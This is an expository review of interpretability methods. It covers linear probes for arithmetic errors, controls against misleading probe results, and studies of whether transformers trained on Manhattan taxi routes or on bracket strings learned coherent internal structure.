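| Qwen3 4B | 23 of 36 | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B, with extended reasoning | 19 of 36 | 0.989 | 0.50 |

The models gave almost no outward sign of the errors. With extended reasoning switched off, no model hedged in any of its 258 test conversations, and measures of uncertainty computed from the models' output probabilities detected the errors far less well than the probes. An auditor could tell from a probe that something was wrong with the input, but not whether it would make the final answer worse.

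The near-chance scores for failure prediction are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers trained the probe to detect errors, and it gives nearly all the altered conversations a high score, so there is little basis for expecting it to rank the harmful ones above the harmless ones. A probe trained on failures might do better. The test also had few failures caused by an error, because an error can spoil only an answer that would otherwise have been right, and the standard models solved only 23–31% of the unaltered problems.

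The same limit applies to an experiment in which the researchers had the models redo the altered step. This reduced the share of error conversations that set off the probe from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoded error was not the immediate cause of the wrong answers. But the errors had lowered accuracy by only 4–8 points, so there was little lost accuracy to recover.

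Behavioural tests leave the opposite ambiguity, because a model that fails to report something may still have registered it. *FactoryBench* (2026) contains 69,691 questions about sensor recordings from industrial robots, many with deliberately introduced faults such as collisions and gripper failures. None of the six language models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, scored above 50% on the questions with fixed answer formats, on a scale where guessing scores zero. A probe could look in the hidden states for faults that a model registered but did not report. However, the window of each recording given to the model includes, by design, the evidence needed for the answer, so the probe might find only that evidence and not a diagnosis.

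### How the verdict changes with depth

In the arithmetic experiment, the result depends on which layer the inspector probes. At layer 0, before any layer has run, the probe scored exactly 0.500 on every model, so an inspector who examined only that layer would have found no trace of the error. After one layer the probe scored 0.88–0.91, and it peaked above 0.98 between roughly 40% and 65% of the way through the model.

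Most of the jump at the first layer could come from attention moving information from earlier tokens to the last position, with no checking of the arithmetic. Goel and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from computation rather than from the identity of the tokens. But they also trained probes on the average of the hidden states at all positions, and on Qwen2.5 3B this gave about 0.91 even at layer 0. The hidden states there are just the token embeddings, so the wrong numbers and units in the text are enough to reveal most of the errors. An attention head that spread its weight evenly over earlier tokens would bring much the same average to the last position.

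The remaining rise, from about 0.9 to 0.99, is harder to explain this way. The researchers also trained probes on four types of error and tested them on a fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and every held-out type, including errors that changed a result by only one. The probes had evidently learned something more general than what each type of error typically looks like.

Researchers usually choose a layer either by a rule of thumb, most often the middle of the network, or by training a probe at every layer and keeping the best. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a test that gives the rule of thumb some support. Probes for hallucination, refusal, flattery and several other properties worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. The open problems named in the survey include why linear probes do better in middle layers than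 at the end of the network.

Even probing every layer may not single one out as most important. When Dimofte and colleagues trained probes for the next move at every layer of GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20. It was 80.0% at layer 15 and peaked at 81.8% at layer 17. For Qwen2.5 3B, Goel and colleagues report layer 22 as the best in one analysis and layer 26 in another, with almost identical scores. Differences this small don't support claims that a model stores a piece of knowledge "at layer 17".

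The choice of token position mattered more in the grid experiment. Dimofte and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to find positions where words about direction had the highest total probability. A linear probe trained on random positions scored 65.5% at other random positions and 75.1% at those found with the lens. The lens was therefore useful for finding where a probe could decode the next move, although the move could hardly be read from the lens output directly.

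### How luck inflates the best layer

Picking the best of many layers also makes a probe look better than it is. Suppose an inspector tests a probe at each of 32 layers, none of which contains any relevant information, on 100 items with two equally common labels. Each probe is guessing, so its accuracy averages 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the 32 results are independent, the highest of them lies on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean:

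$$50\% + 2.07 \times 5\% \approx 60\%$$

A probe that guesses at random reaches 60% accuracy only about 3% of the time, but the best of 32 such probes, one per layer, does so about 60% of the time. If the inspector also tries 20 token positions at every layer, the expected best of the 640 results is around 65%.

Neighbouring layers of a real transformer have similar hidden states, because each layer adds to what is already there. Their probes tend to make the same lucky guesses, so picking the best of 32 real layers inflates accuracy less than picking the best of 32 independent probes. The inflation also shrinks with more data: with 1,000 items, the best of 32 independent guessing probes would average about 53%.

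An inspector can remove this bias by choosing the layer on one set of data and reporting accuracy on another. Gekhman and colleagues did this, choosing the layer on about 200 separate questions. Goel and colleagues report the same score they used to choose the layer, but luck in choosing the layer cannot explain an AUROC of 0.99.

### Checking what the probe learned by itself

When the same words keep appearing, a flexible probe can do well even on new data by memorising a label for each word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, they would give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep that label wherever the word occurs. Nothing in the model's training can have prepared it for these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

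$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% is weak evidence about the model. A simpler probe that scores 93% and 60% is better evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

Selectivity cannot reveal whether the property was already plain from the input. For that, researchers train the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment of 2009, in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper proposes comparing every probing result with results from $B$ random networks:

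$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

A small $p$ means that random networks rarely match the trained one. The researchers applied this test to BERT, a language model from 2018, using 100 random networks and probes that predicted whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. Someone who had compared BERT only with guessing would have attributed to training a result that random weights produce just as well.

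Random layers can do this because they scramble their input without destroying the information in it. A review containing "terrible" still produces a different hidden state from one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. BERT's later layers did have a growing advantage over the random networks, so the result does not show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since much of it is already in the embeddings.

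The type of random network affects what the test can show. In a third experiment, the researchers used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's representations of their names. They kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. Probes on the trained model's last layers did clearly better than probes on the random ones, so the trained layers had added something, but a large part of the apparent knowledge of geography was already in the embeddings.

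*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for such results. If a network turns its input into enough random features, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property of the input. In the paper's simulation, a random network about 100 units wide was enough for a linear probe to recover two hidden quantities almost perfectly. The researchers also probed a pretrained vision model, DINOv3, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The probe explained 88% of the variation in position, compared with 33% for an untrained copy. When they tuned the strength of the probe's penalty on large weights, the figure for the untrained copy rose to 66%. A comparison with an untrained network can therefore exaggerate the effect of training if the inspector doesn't tune the probe for both networks.

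Shuffling the labels is another common check, though researchers can overstate its results too. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) used BERT's embeddings to predict the properties that people associate with everyday concepts. On one dataset, a measure of agreement between predicted and actual properties was 0.25, two and a half times the 0.10 they got after shuffling the properties among the concepts, yet they describe the two scores as nearly the same. A more troubling result is that the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23 when they replaced just the category of each concept with a random one. A good score on this measure is therefore poor evidence that the embeddings contain the right categories.

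### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Suppose a probe passes all these checks. The information is then in the hidden state because of the model's training, but the model may still not use it. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests for use by deleting the property and observing what happens. The researcher trains a linear probe, takes the direction $w$ that it relies on, scaled to length one, and removes that direction from the hidden state:

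$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

Other directions may carry the same property, so the researcher trains a new probe on what remains and repeats the removal until no linear probe succeeds. The model then continues from the altered hidden state. If its output hardly changes, it was not relying on the property in a form that a linear probe can read. Removing the same number of random directions instead shows how much of any change comes from general damage.

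Goel and colleagues do not claim that their models use the encoded errors, and they leave patching experiments to future work. Until someone runs them, the title *The Knowing-Saying Gap* overstates the evidence. The probes show that altered and unaltered conversations lead to different hidden states, but not that a model knows about an error and does not state it.

### What a linear probe can miss

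A probe can also miss information that the model has. Linear probes look for a property along a straight line, but models store some information in other shapes. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers arranged in a spiral in several other models.

Suppose a model stores the month as one of twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, and nowhere else. A linear probe divides the circle with a straight cut, so it can separate summer from winter. It cannot separate the months with 31 days from the others, because these are scattered around the circle. Even the best cuts, such as one that puts July to January on the 31-day side, classify only eight of the twelve months correctly. An inspector might conclude that the model has no information about the lengths of months, although later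 layers could map every point to the right length.

A more flexible probe would classify all twelve months correctly, but it could do so by memorising them, so the inspector would again need a control task. The inspector may underestimate what the model knows if the probe has too little capacity, or overestimate it if the probe has too much.

Lee and colleagues also describe research on how models relate pairs such as a country and its capital or a company and its chief executive. A linear map could predict the capital from the country's hidden state, but the same method worked poorly for chief executives, even though the models had learned both kinds of fact well. The models' answers revealed knowledge that the linear method missed. The choice of labels can also make a probe miss knowledge. Probes of a model trained on the board game Othello failed with the labels "black" and "white" but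 succeeded with "mine" and "yours".

Networks can also store more properties than they have dimensions, so the directions for different properties must overlap. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a linear probe can then fail even though every property has its own direction. They conclude that high probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a model represents a property linearly.

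### The best case for hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues answer much of this criticism well. They accept that a probe which labels single statements as true or false may only be detecting the model's uncertainty, but their measure compares answers to the same question. A probe that detected only uncertainty about the question would give all answers to that question similar scores and rank them no better than chance. To avoid the same problem in training, they used mostly questions the model could answer, so that the probe had to learn the difference between right and wrong answers.

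The controls used in other studies also cast less doubt on probe results here. A probe that can memorise parts of speech still cannot memorise marriages absent from its training data, and random weights cannot contain the fact that one particular person married another. If a probe reliably picks the right spouse from a list of plausible ones, the fact probably came from the model.

People who argue that a model has hidden knowledge can also accept that the model does not use it. They claim only that the information is encoded and fails to reach the output, so an ablation that changed nothing would be consistent with their view. Whether such information counts as knowledge depends on the purpose. Someone predicting the model's answers can ignore information that never affects them, but it matters to a developer worried about leaking secrets, because further training or another way of asking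 might bring it out.

Surface clues are a more serious problem for the reply. Spouses often share a surname, so a probe could prefer matching names even if the model has no record of the marriage. The correct answers in the probe's training set all matched the wording of Wikidata, an online database, while the wrong ones were sampled from the model with extra randomness, so the probe could also have learned to prefer answers that look like database entries. In the test, the correct answers that the researchers added by hand also came from Wikidata, and in more than half of the questions these were the only correct answers available.

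One of their experiments largely avoids this second problem because it used only answers that the models had generated. Taking the single most likely token at each step gave 21.2% correct answers on average. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability gave 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe ranked highest gave 23.7%. The probe seems to pick up something that the generation probabilities miss, but the gain is small. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the lists, the probe's figure rose to 32.0%. Most of the evidence for deeply hidden knowledge comes from that increase. The researchers could test this evidence by also adding wrong names from the same database. If the probe often ranked those first as well, much of the increase would come from the wording of the answers.

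## Whether a transformer trained on taxi routes learned the street map

Claims about hidden knowledge are hard to check when nobody can list everything a model might know. A street map is finite, so researchers can compare what a model has learned with the complete map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Two common tests suggested that the models had learned the map, but after stricter tests the researchers concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". In 2026 another group looked inside one of these models and found an accurate map.

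### The routes and the usual tests

Each training example lists an origin, a destination, a series of moves in any of eight compass directions, and a marker that ends the route. The junctions appear only as arbitrary labels, so the routes are a model's only information about how Manhattan's 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets connect.

Vafa and colleagues built three training sets. For the shortest-path set, they took the start and end points of real taxi rides from 2014 and computed 2.9 million shortest routes. For the noisy set, they added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic and recomputed the routes, which gave 31 million. The random-walk set contains 91 million routes made by picking a street at random at every junction, so the destination is wherever the walk ends. The model trained on the shortest-path set has 12 layers, and the models trained on the other two sets have 48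 each.

All three models did well on the usual tests. Their top prediction for the next move was legal almost 100% of the time, compared with 3% for an untrained network. A linear probe on the last layer identified the current junction in 91% of cases for the shortest-path model, 92% for the noisy one and 99% for the random-walk one. The shortest-path model also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of junctions.

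But legal moves are weak evidence of a map. The researchers describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random without looking at the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The probe result is also inconclusive, because a model might not use a position that a probe can decode.

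### Two stricter measures

A small town with four junctions illustrates how the stricter measures work. Junction A is in the north-west and B is in the north-east. C is south of A, and D is south of B. Two-way streets join A to B, A to C and B to D, but no street joins C to D.

| Junction | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| A | east (to B), south (to C) |
| B | west (to A), south (to D) |
| C | north (to A) |
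| D | north (to B) |

Sequence compression tests whether a model treats two routes to the same place alike. Suppose two taxis are heading for D. One went north from C and the other went west from B. Both are now at A, so the same continuations are legal for both, such as "east, south, stop". A model fails if it accepts a continuation after one route and rejects it after the other. It accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, which Vafa and colleagues set at 0.01. They generated 30 complete continuations after one route and checked them after the other, and the model failed the pair if it rejected any step.

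Sequence distinction tests whether a model can tell two different places apart. North is the only legal move at both C and D, so the test needs a second move to distinguish them: "north, east" is legal only from C, and "north, west" only from D.

To score this, let $R$ be the set of continuations that really are legal from C but not from D. Let $M$ be the set that the model accepts after a route to C but not after a route to D. $R_{\min}$ and $M_{\min}$ keep only the continuations that don't begin with a shorter member of the same set. Then

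$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M_{\min} \cap R|}{|M_{\min}|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|R_{\min} \cap M|}{|R_{\min}|}$$

If we ignore the stop marker and count only continuations of up to five moves, $R_{\min}$ has two members: "north, east" and "north, south, north, east". If a model handles "north, east" correctly but accepts the longer continuation after both routes, its recall is 1/2. Suppose it also accepts "north, west" after the route to C and rejects it after the route to D, when it should do the opposite. Then $M_{\min}$ contains one correct continuation and one wrong one, so the model's precision is also 1/2.

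In the compression test, both routes end at the same junction, so $R$ is empty and recall is undefined. The pair scores 1 if $M$ is also empty and 0 otherwise.

### The verdict of 2024

| Training routes | Legal next move | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
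| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The models trained on shortest paths scored poorly on all three new metrics. The model trained on random walks distinguished different places almost perfectly but failed half of the compression tests.

The random-walk model's compression score of 0.50 depends heavily on the threshold. In a smaller check, the score was 0.16 with a threshold of 0.1 and 0.79 with a threshold of 0.0001. Both distinction scores were still at least 0.97 at the lower threshold. Vafa and colleagues regard their conclusion as stable because no threshold gave good scores on everything, but 0.79 suggests a much more accurate map than 0.16 does. The compression score also depended on the length of the continuations. When they compared only the next move, the same model scored 100%, so the disagreements arose further along the route.

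The researchers also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. They had the model generate routes between 6,400 pairs of junctions and traced them on the real map. Where a route made an illegal move, an algorithm added the false street that let the rest of the route continue legally for longest. The resulting map had streets that ran in physically impossible directions or crossed above other streets as flyovers. As a control, the researchers put random errors into correct routes, at the same rate as the model's failures, and got a much cleaner map. They concluded that the model's errors were not just occasional mistakes in writing out directions from a correct map.

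In their last, more practical test, they sometimes replaced the model's chosen move with a different legal one, and the model had to continue from there. Each move had the same fixed probability of being replaced. Random detours could use any legal move, while adversarial detours used the legal move that the model ranked lowest. There was always still a legal route to the destination. The table gives the share of valid routes.

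| Training routes | Detours | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
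| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

When one move in a hundred was a detour, about a third of the shortest-path model's routes failed. The random-walk model performed well until detours made up most of the route. It had also done much better than the other two models on the stricter measures, although all three were about equally good at choosing legal next moves.

### Longer training and nearer destinations

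The random-walk model had gone through its training data only once. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues found that performance was usually still improving at that point, so they trained a narrower 48-layer model on the same routes for six passes. It scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of its routes with 75% random detours. A second model, which also learned to predict its own next hidden state, scored 0.71 and completed 95%. The second model's reconstructed map still had false streets, but they were sparse and mostly local.

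Teoh and colleagues had also made the test easier by using only destinations up to 50 moves away, where the original study allowed up to 100. They did not want to mistake poor long-range planning for a bad map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later ran the original test on both models. The ordinary one scored 0.523 on compression, almost the same as the 0.524 they measured for the 2024 model, and the other scored 0.556. Most of the apparent improvement in compression therefore came from the nearer destinations. The newer models did complete more routes with adversarial detours on the original test, about 78% compared with 63% for the 2024 model.

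### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues then examined the 2024 random-walk model itself, which they call TaxiGPT. For each junction, they averaged the hidden states from many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per junction. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they picked the junction whose average was closest to the current hidden state. At layer 18 of 48, this method identified the correct junction on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of junctions.

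To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped one for another in its hidden state. Suppose a taxi in the four-junction town is at A and heading for B, so the correct move is east. The researchers would subtract A's direction from the hidden state and add D's. If the model relies on this signal for the taxi's position, it should now predict north, the correct move from D. In 200 such scenes from Manhattan, the model made the predicted switch 93% of the time. It made the switch 8% of the time when the edit used random junctions, and never without an edit. The paper also reports success for 99.3% of testable junctions, counting any junction where the edit worked at least once. The edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94% of junctions.

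The evidence for streets is good but less complete. Applying the logit lens to the junction directions at layer 31 recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of junctions. Probes trained to predict where each move would lead were right 89.2% of the time at held-out junctions. In a third test, the researchers added a junction's direction to an otherwise neutral context and gave the model a move. The correct next junction's signal then grew more than any other junction's for 76.6% of streets.

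A model can have an accurate street map and still fail to reach its destination, because a map alone doesn't determine which way to go. Beckmann and colleagues found a separate signal for the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they ablated it, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away dropped from 94% to 23%.

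### Superposition and slips

The junction directions also interfere with one another, because there are too many for them all to be at right angles. Beckmann and colleagues found 4,516 junction directions in TaxiGPT's 1,600-dimensional residual stream, with 90% of their variation confined to 244 dimensions.

Researchers call it superposition when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

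Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is about 0.31, so a feature active with strength 1 makes each of its neighbours appear active with strength 0.31. A nonlinear step can filter out these false signals as long as few features are active at once. High-dimensional spaces have room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, which keeps the interference between most pairs small.

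Junctions suit superposition because a taxi is only ever at one of them. But in TaxiGPT, the average angle between a junction's direction and its nearest neighbour is only 48°, a cosine of about 0.67. Let $w$ be the strength of the signal for the true junction, and let $c$ be the cosine between its direction and that of a wrong junction. Even without noise, the wrong junction gets a score of $cw$. It overtakes the true one if noise favours it by an amount $n$ such that

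$$n > (1 - c)\,w$$

Beckmann and colleagues repaired weak signals by raising their strength, $w$, to 509. At that strength, a neighbour with a cosine of 0.67 overtakes the true junction only if noise gives it an advantage of about 168. At the median strength in the worst group of failures, 171, an advantage of about 56 would be enough.

The researchers call it a slip when a wrong junction has the highest score. They looked for slips on the kind of rides that Vafa and colleagues had used to draw their map. The shortest routes for these rides had a median length of 32 moves, compared with 9 for rides like those in training. The model reached its destination on 81% of the longer rides and made an illegal move on 8.5%. More than half of the rides with an illegal move went wrong after at least 60 moves, with at least 20 still to go. Such states made up 5.4% of the test but only 0.1% of ordinary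 rides, so the model had seen very few of them in training. The position signal was unusually weak in these states.

In about a quarter of the 1,681 illegal moves the researchers studied, the junction with the highest score was a wrong one whose direction was fairly similar to the true junction's. In another quarter, the true junction still had the highest score, but other active junctions promoted moves that were legal only at those junctions. In 29%, the position signal had degraded so far that an unrelated junction had the highest score. Most of the rest occurred while a signal to give up and stop was active.

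Edits to the hidden state support this explanation. Removing the noise from the position signal reduced the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. The researchers also caused errors by adding a wrong junction's direction to 400 states that had been working properly. At the highest strength they tried, the model's preferred move became illegal in 48% of cases, and each of those moves was legal at the wrong junction. Random edits produced illegal moves in up to 12% of cases.

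### Affordance packing

Some errors in the model's position signal do no immediate harm. In the small town, the only legal move from either C or D is north, so if the signal briefly favours D while the taxi is at C, the next move will still be legal.

TaxiGPT's junction directions make harmless slips of this kind more likely. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the junctions into 104 groups by their legal moves and found that 91% had a direction closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. They call this affordance packing, where an affordance is something a place allows one to do. The 91% is somewhat inflated, because each group's average includes the junction under test. For 61% of junctions, the junction with the closest direction had the same legal moves.

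The wrong junction typically allowed all the same moves as the true one when the model recovered from a slip, but only a third of them when the slip led to an illegal move. This fits the idea that packing protects the model, but measuring how many errors packing prevents would require comparing the model with one that lacks it.

Recovery also depends on earlier positions, because the model computes its current position partly from the position signals at previous moves. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, removing those signals reduced the accuracy of decoding the current junction from 99.8% to 14.8%, while keeping only the last six preserved 91.7%. Earlier readings can therefore correct a wrong one. On the difficult rides, TaxiGPT slipped at 1.5% of moves and recovered within five moves about two-thirds of the time.

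Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, had noticed a similar grouping and interpreted it less favourably. They fine-tuned models trained on Othello games to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones, as if the models had recovered only as much of the board as they needed. TaxiGPT shows that a model can group places by their legal moves and still distinguish the places within a group. That doesn't refute the Othello result, which concerns what a model relies on when it learns a new task. Beckmann and colleagues tested their model only on taxi routes, so it is still unknown whether it would use its map for another purpose.

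### What the compression and detour tests measured

If the random-walk model has a good map, its compression score of about 0.5 needs another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues decoded the position at the end of both routes in each of 146 test pairs. The decoded position was the correct shared junction every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test.

They then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 for destinations one to four moves away and 0.167 for destinations 61 to 99 moves away, where illegal moves were about 150 times as frequent. Longer continuations give the model more chances to fail, but length can't explain most of the drop. The score fell from 0.700 for destinations 31 to 45 moves away to 0.167 for the farthest ones, while the median continuation grew only from 83 moves to 85. The score therefore depends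 heavily on how hard the rest of the ride is, and a low score doesn't show that the model misjudged where the two routes had met.

A high compression score can also mislead, because a model can pass the test by producing the same wrong continuations for two routes. Early in training, a smaller model scored 0.404 even though only 1.8% of its difficult rides avoided illegal moves.

Adversarial detours cause trouble in a similar way. They usually lead away from the destination, so a long series of them leaves the taxi far from its goal late in the ride, where the position signal is weak. A single forced move did not weaken the signal more than a move the model generated itself.

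As a final check, the researchers added the correct junction's direction to the hidden state after every move:

| Test | Without the added signal | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Routes completed with 75% adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The extra signal removed about two-thirds of the failures on difficult rides, but only about a quarter of those with detours and a third of those in the compression test. Poor localisation is clearly one cause. The remaining failures could come from poor planning, errors in the map, or an added signal too weak to overcome the noise.

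### What survives of each verdict

Vafa and colleagues were right that the random-walk model is unreliable on long or disrupted routes, and a driver following its directions would get lost whatever the cause. But they were not justified in inferring that its internal map is incoherent. Their control with random errors was meant to rule out a good map with faulty output, but it tested only one kind of fault. If the model's position signal jumps to another junction, the next moves may be legal from there but not from the taxi's real position. The algorithm then has to draw a strange street to connect the two positions. A random error in an otherwise correct route is easier to accommodate because the remaining moves still fit the real map.

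The 2024 conclusion is much better supported for the models trained on shortest paths. Using the same averaging method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7% of junctions in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one. Editing the position worked in more than half of the scenes for only 15–17% of junctions. The low decoding figure is partly due to the method, because a trained probe reached 92.3% accuracy on the shortest-path model, compared with 53.9% for averaging. But editing along the probe's directions changed the model's moves even less often than editing along the averages, so the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

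More training has not fixed the weaknesses of models trained on shortest paths. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes models trained on those routes for 30 passes. Some of the models also learned to predict several moves ahead. Compression ranged from 0.11 to 0.14, and random detours at 1% of moves still caused more than a quarter of the routes to fail. Beckmann and colleagues likewise found that the choice of training routes mattered more than the model's size or training objective. Shortest paths show a model very few ways of reaching each junction, and almost never show what to do after a wrong turn.

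The two usual tests gave the right result for the random-walk model, but they gave nearly the same result for models with a far poorer map. Scores on the position probe ranged only from 91% to 99%.

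## Judging bracket-matching transformers by one attention pattern or weight matrix

Researchers who study how transformers match brackets have often started by looking at one attention pattern inside the model. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that such a pattern can be uninformative about how the model solves the task. They also found that trained models usually solve it without the pattern researchers expected from earlier work.

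### Brackets and the stack

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and no pairs cross. For example, "[()]" is balanced but "([)]" is not. Balanced strings form a Dyck language, and they are useful for research because sentences and computer programs nest in a similar way. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones.

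A programmer would check a string's brackets with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. The program adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes it when it reaches the matching closing bracket. The latest bracket still on the stack determines which closing bracket may come next. After "([]", the stack holds only "(", so the only legal closing bracket is ")".

A transformer has no stack, but an attention head could do a stack's job by attending to the bracket that would be on top. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found a head that did this in a two-layer model. At each closing bracket, it put nearly all its weight on the last unmatched opening bracket, or on a special start token if none was left. They concluded that the network "performs computations similar to a stack automaton". Yao, Peng and colleagues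 (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, proved that two layers are enough if nesting depth is limited. In their design, the first layer counts the depth and the second uses it to find the last unclosed bracket. These results made it natural to judge whether a model had learned the rule by whether it showed a stack-like pattern.

The 2020 results already included an exception, a model that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained without the start token. Its attention almost never matched a stack, even on strings of 40–50 brackets, a length it had trained on, yet its accuracy on those strings was close to perfect. On strings of 76–100 brackets of two types, it got only 14.5% entirely right, compared with 93.3% for the model with the start token. The missing pattern was a poor guide to competence at familiar lengths, though it may have been a sign of trouble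 with longer strings.

### Why a matched pair must cancel

Wen and colleagues studied a two-layer model in which the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth, and asked what the second layer must do to predict perfectly at every length. Once a pair has closed, it has no effect on which brackets may come next, so the two brackets' contributions to the second layer must cancel.

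Let $x$ be the first layer's output at some position, and $q$ its output at the current position, which holds a closing bracket. Before normalisation, the position contributes

$$u(x, q) = \exp\!\big(x^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, q\big)\, W_V x$$

The exponential sets how much weight the head gives the position, and $W_V x$ is the vector the head takes from that position. If $e_o$ and $e_c$ are the outputs at an opening bracket and its closing partner, the pair contributes $s = u(e_o, q) + u(e_c, q)$.

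To show that $s$ must be zero, the researchers borrow an idea from the pumping lemma, a classic result about repeating part of a string. Take a string with an unmatched bracket and insert $\beta$ copies of a completed pair. The correct continuation stays the same, but the head's total changes from $v$ to $v + \beta s$. The model then normalises this total, and as $\beta$ grows,

$$\frac{v + \beta s}{\lVert v + \beta s \rVert} \;\to\; \frac{s}{\lVert s \rVert}$$

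The limit doesn't depend on $v$, which held the information about the unmatched bracket. Suppose an unmatched "(" contributes $(1, 0)$, an unmatched "[" contributes $(0, 1)$, and each completed pair leaves a remainder of $(0.1, 0.1)$. With no completed pairs, the two cases are 90° apart. The angle is 37° after ten pairs, 5° after a hundred, and about half a degree after a thousand. Unless the remainder $s$ is zero, the model must eventually give nearly the same prediction in both cases, and it can't be right in both.

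If $s = 0$, the two contributions have equal length and opposite directions. Equating their lengths and taking logarithms gives

$$(e_o - e_c)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, q = \ln\frac{\lVert W_V e_c \rVert}{\lVert W_V e_o \rVert}$$

(This leaves out the subtraction of the mean that is part of normalisation.) The right-hand side doesn't contain $q$, so the left-hand side must be the same for any two closing brackets $q_1$ and $q_2$ that leave something open:

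$$(e_o - e_c)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(q_1 - q_2) = 0$$

This requirement, called the balance condition, restricts only how the scores of two partners differ, so many attention patterns satisfy it. Wen and colleagues also prove a converse, that any attention weights meeting the condition can be part of a perfect model if the first layer's outputs are sufficiently distinct and the feed-forward block is large enough.

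### Solving the task with uniform attention

The simplest way to meet the condition is to set $W_K$ and $W_Q$ to zero. Every score is then zero, and the head spreads its weight evenly over all positions so far. A model with uniform attention in both layers can still handle strings of any length, as long as their depth is limited.

Its first layer averages over the string, which gives the balance of opening and closing brackets relative to the single start token, and therefore the depth. In the second layer, each opening bracket contributes a direction reserved for its type and level, and its partner contributes the opposite. For the string "([][()", the contributions are:

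| Bracket | Depth after it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | + round, level 1 |
| [ | 2 | + square, level 2 |
| ] | 1 | − square, level 2 |
| [ | 2 | + square, level 2 |
| ( | 3 | + round, level 3 |
| ) | 2 | − round, level 3 |

"Round, level 1" and "square, level 2" remain, which are exactly the contents of the programmer's stack. The current depth is 2, so the feed-forward block selects the square bracket at level 2, and the legal closing bracket is "]". When the researchers fixed attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the model, it reached more than 99% accuracy.

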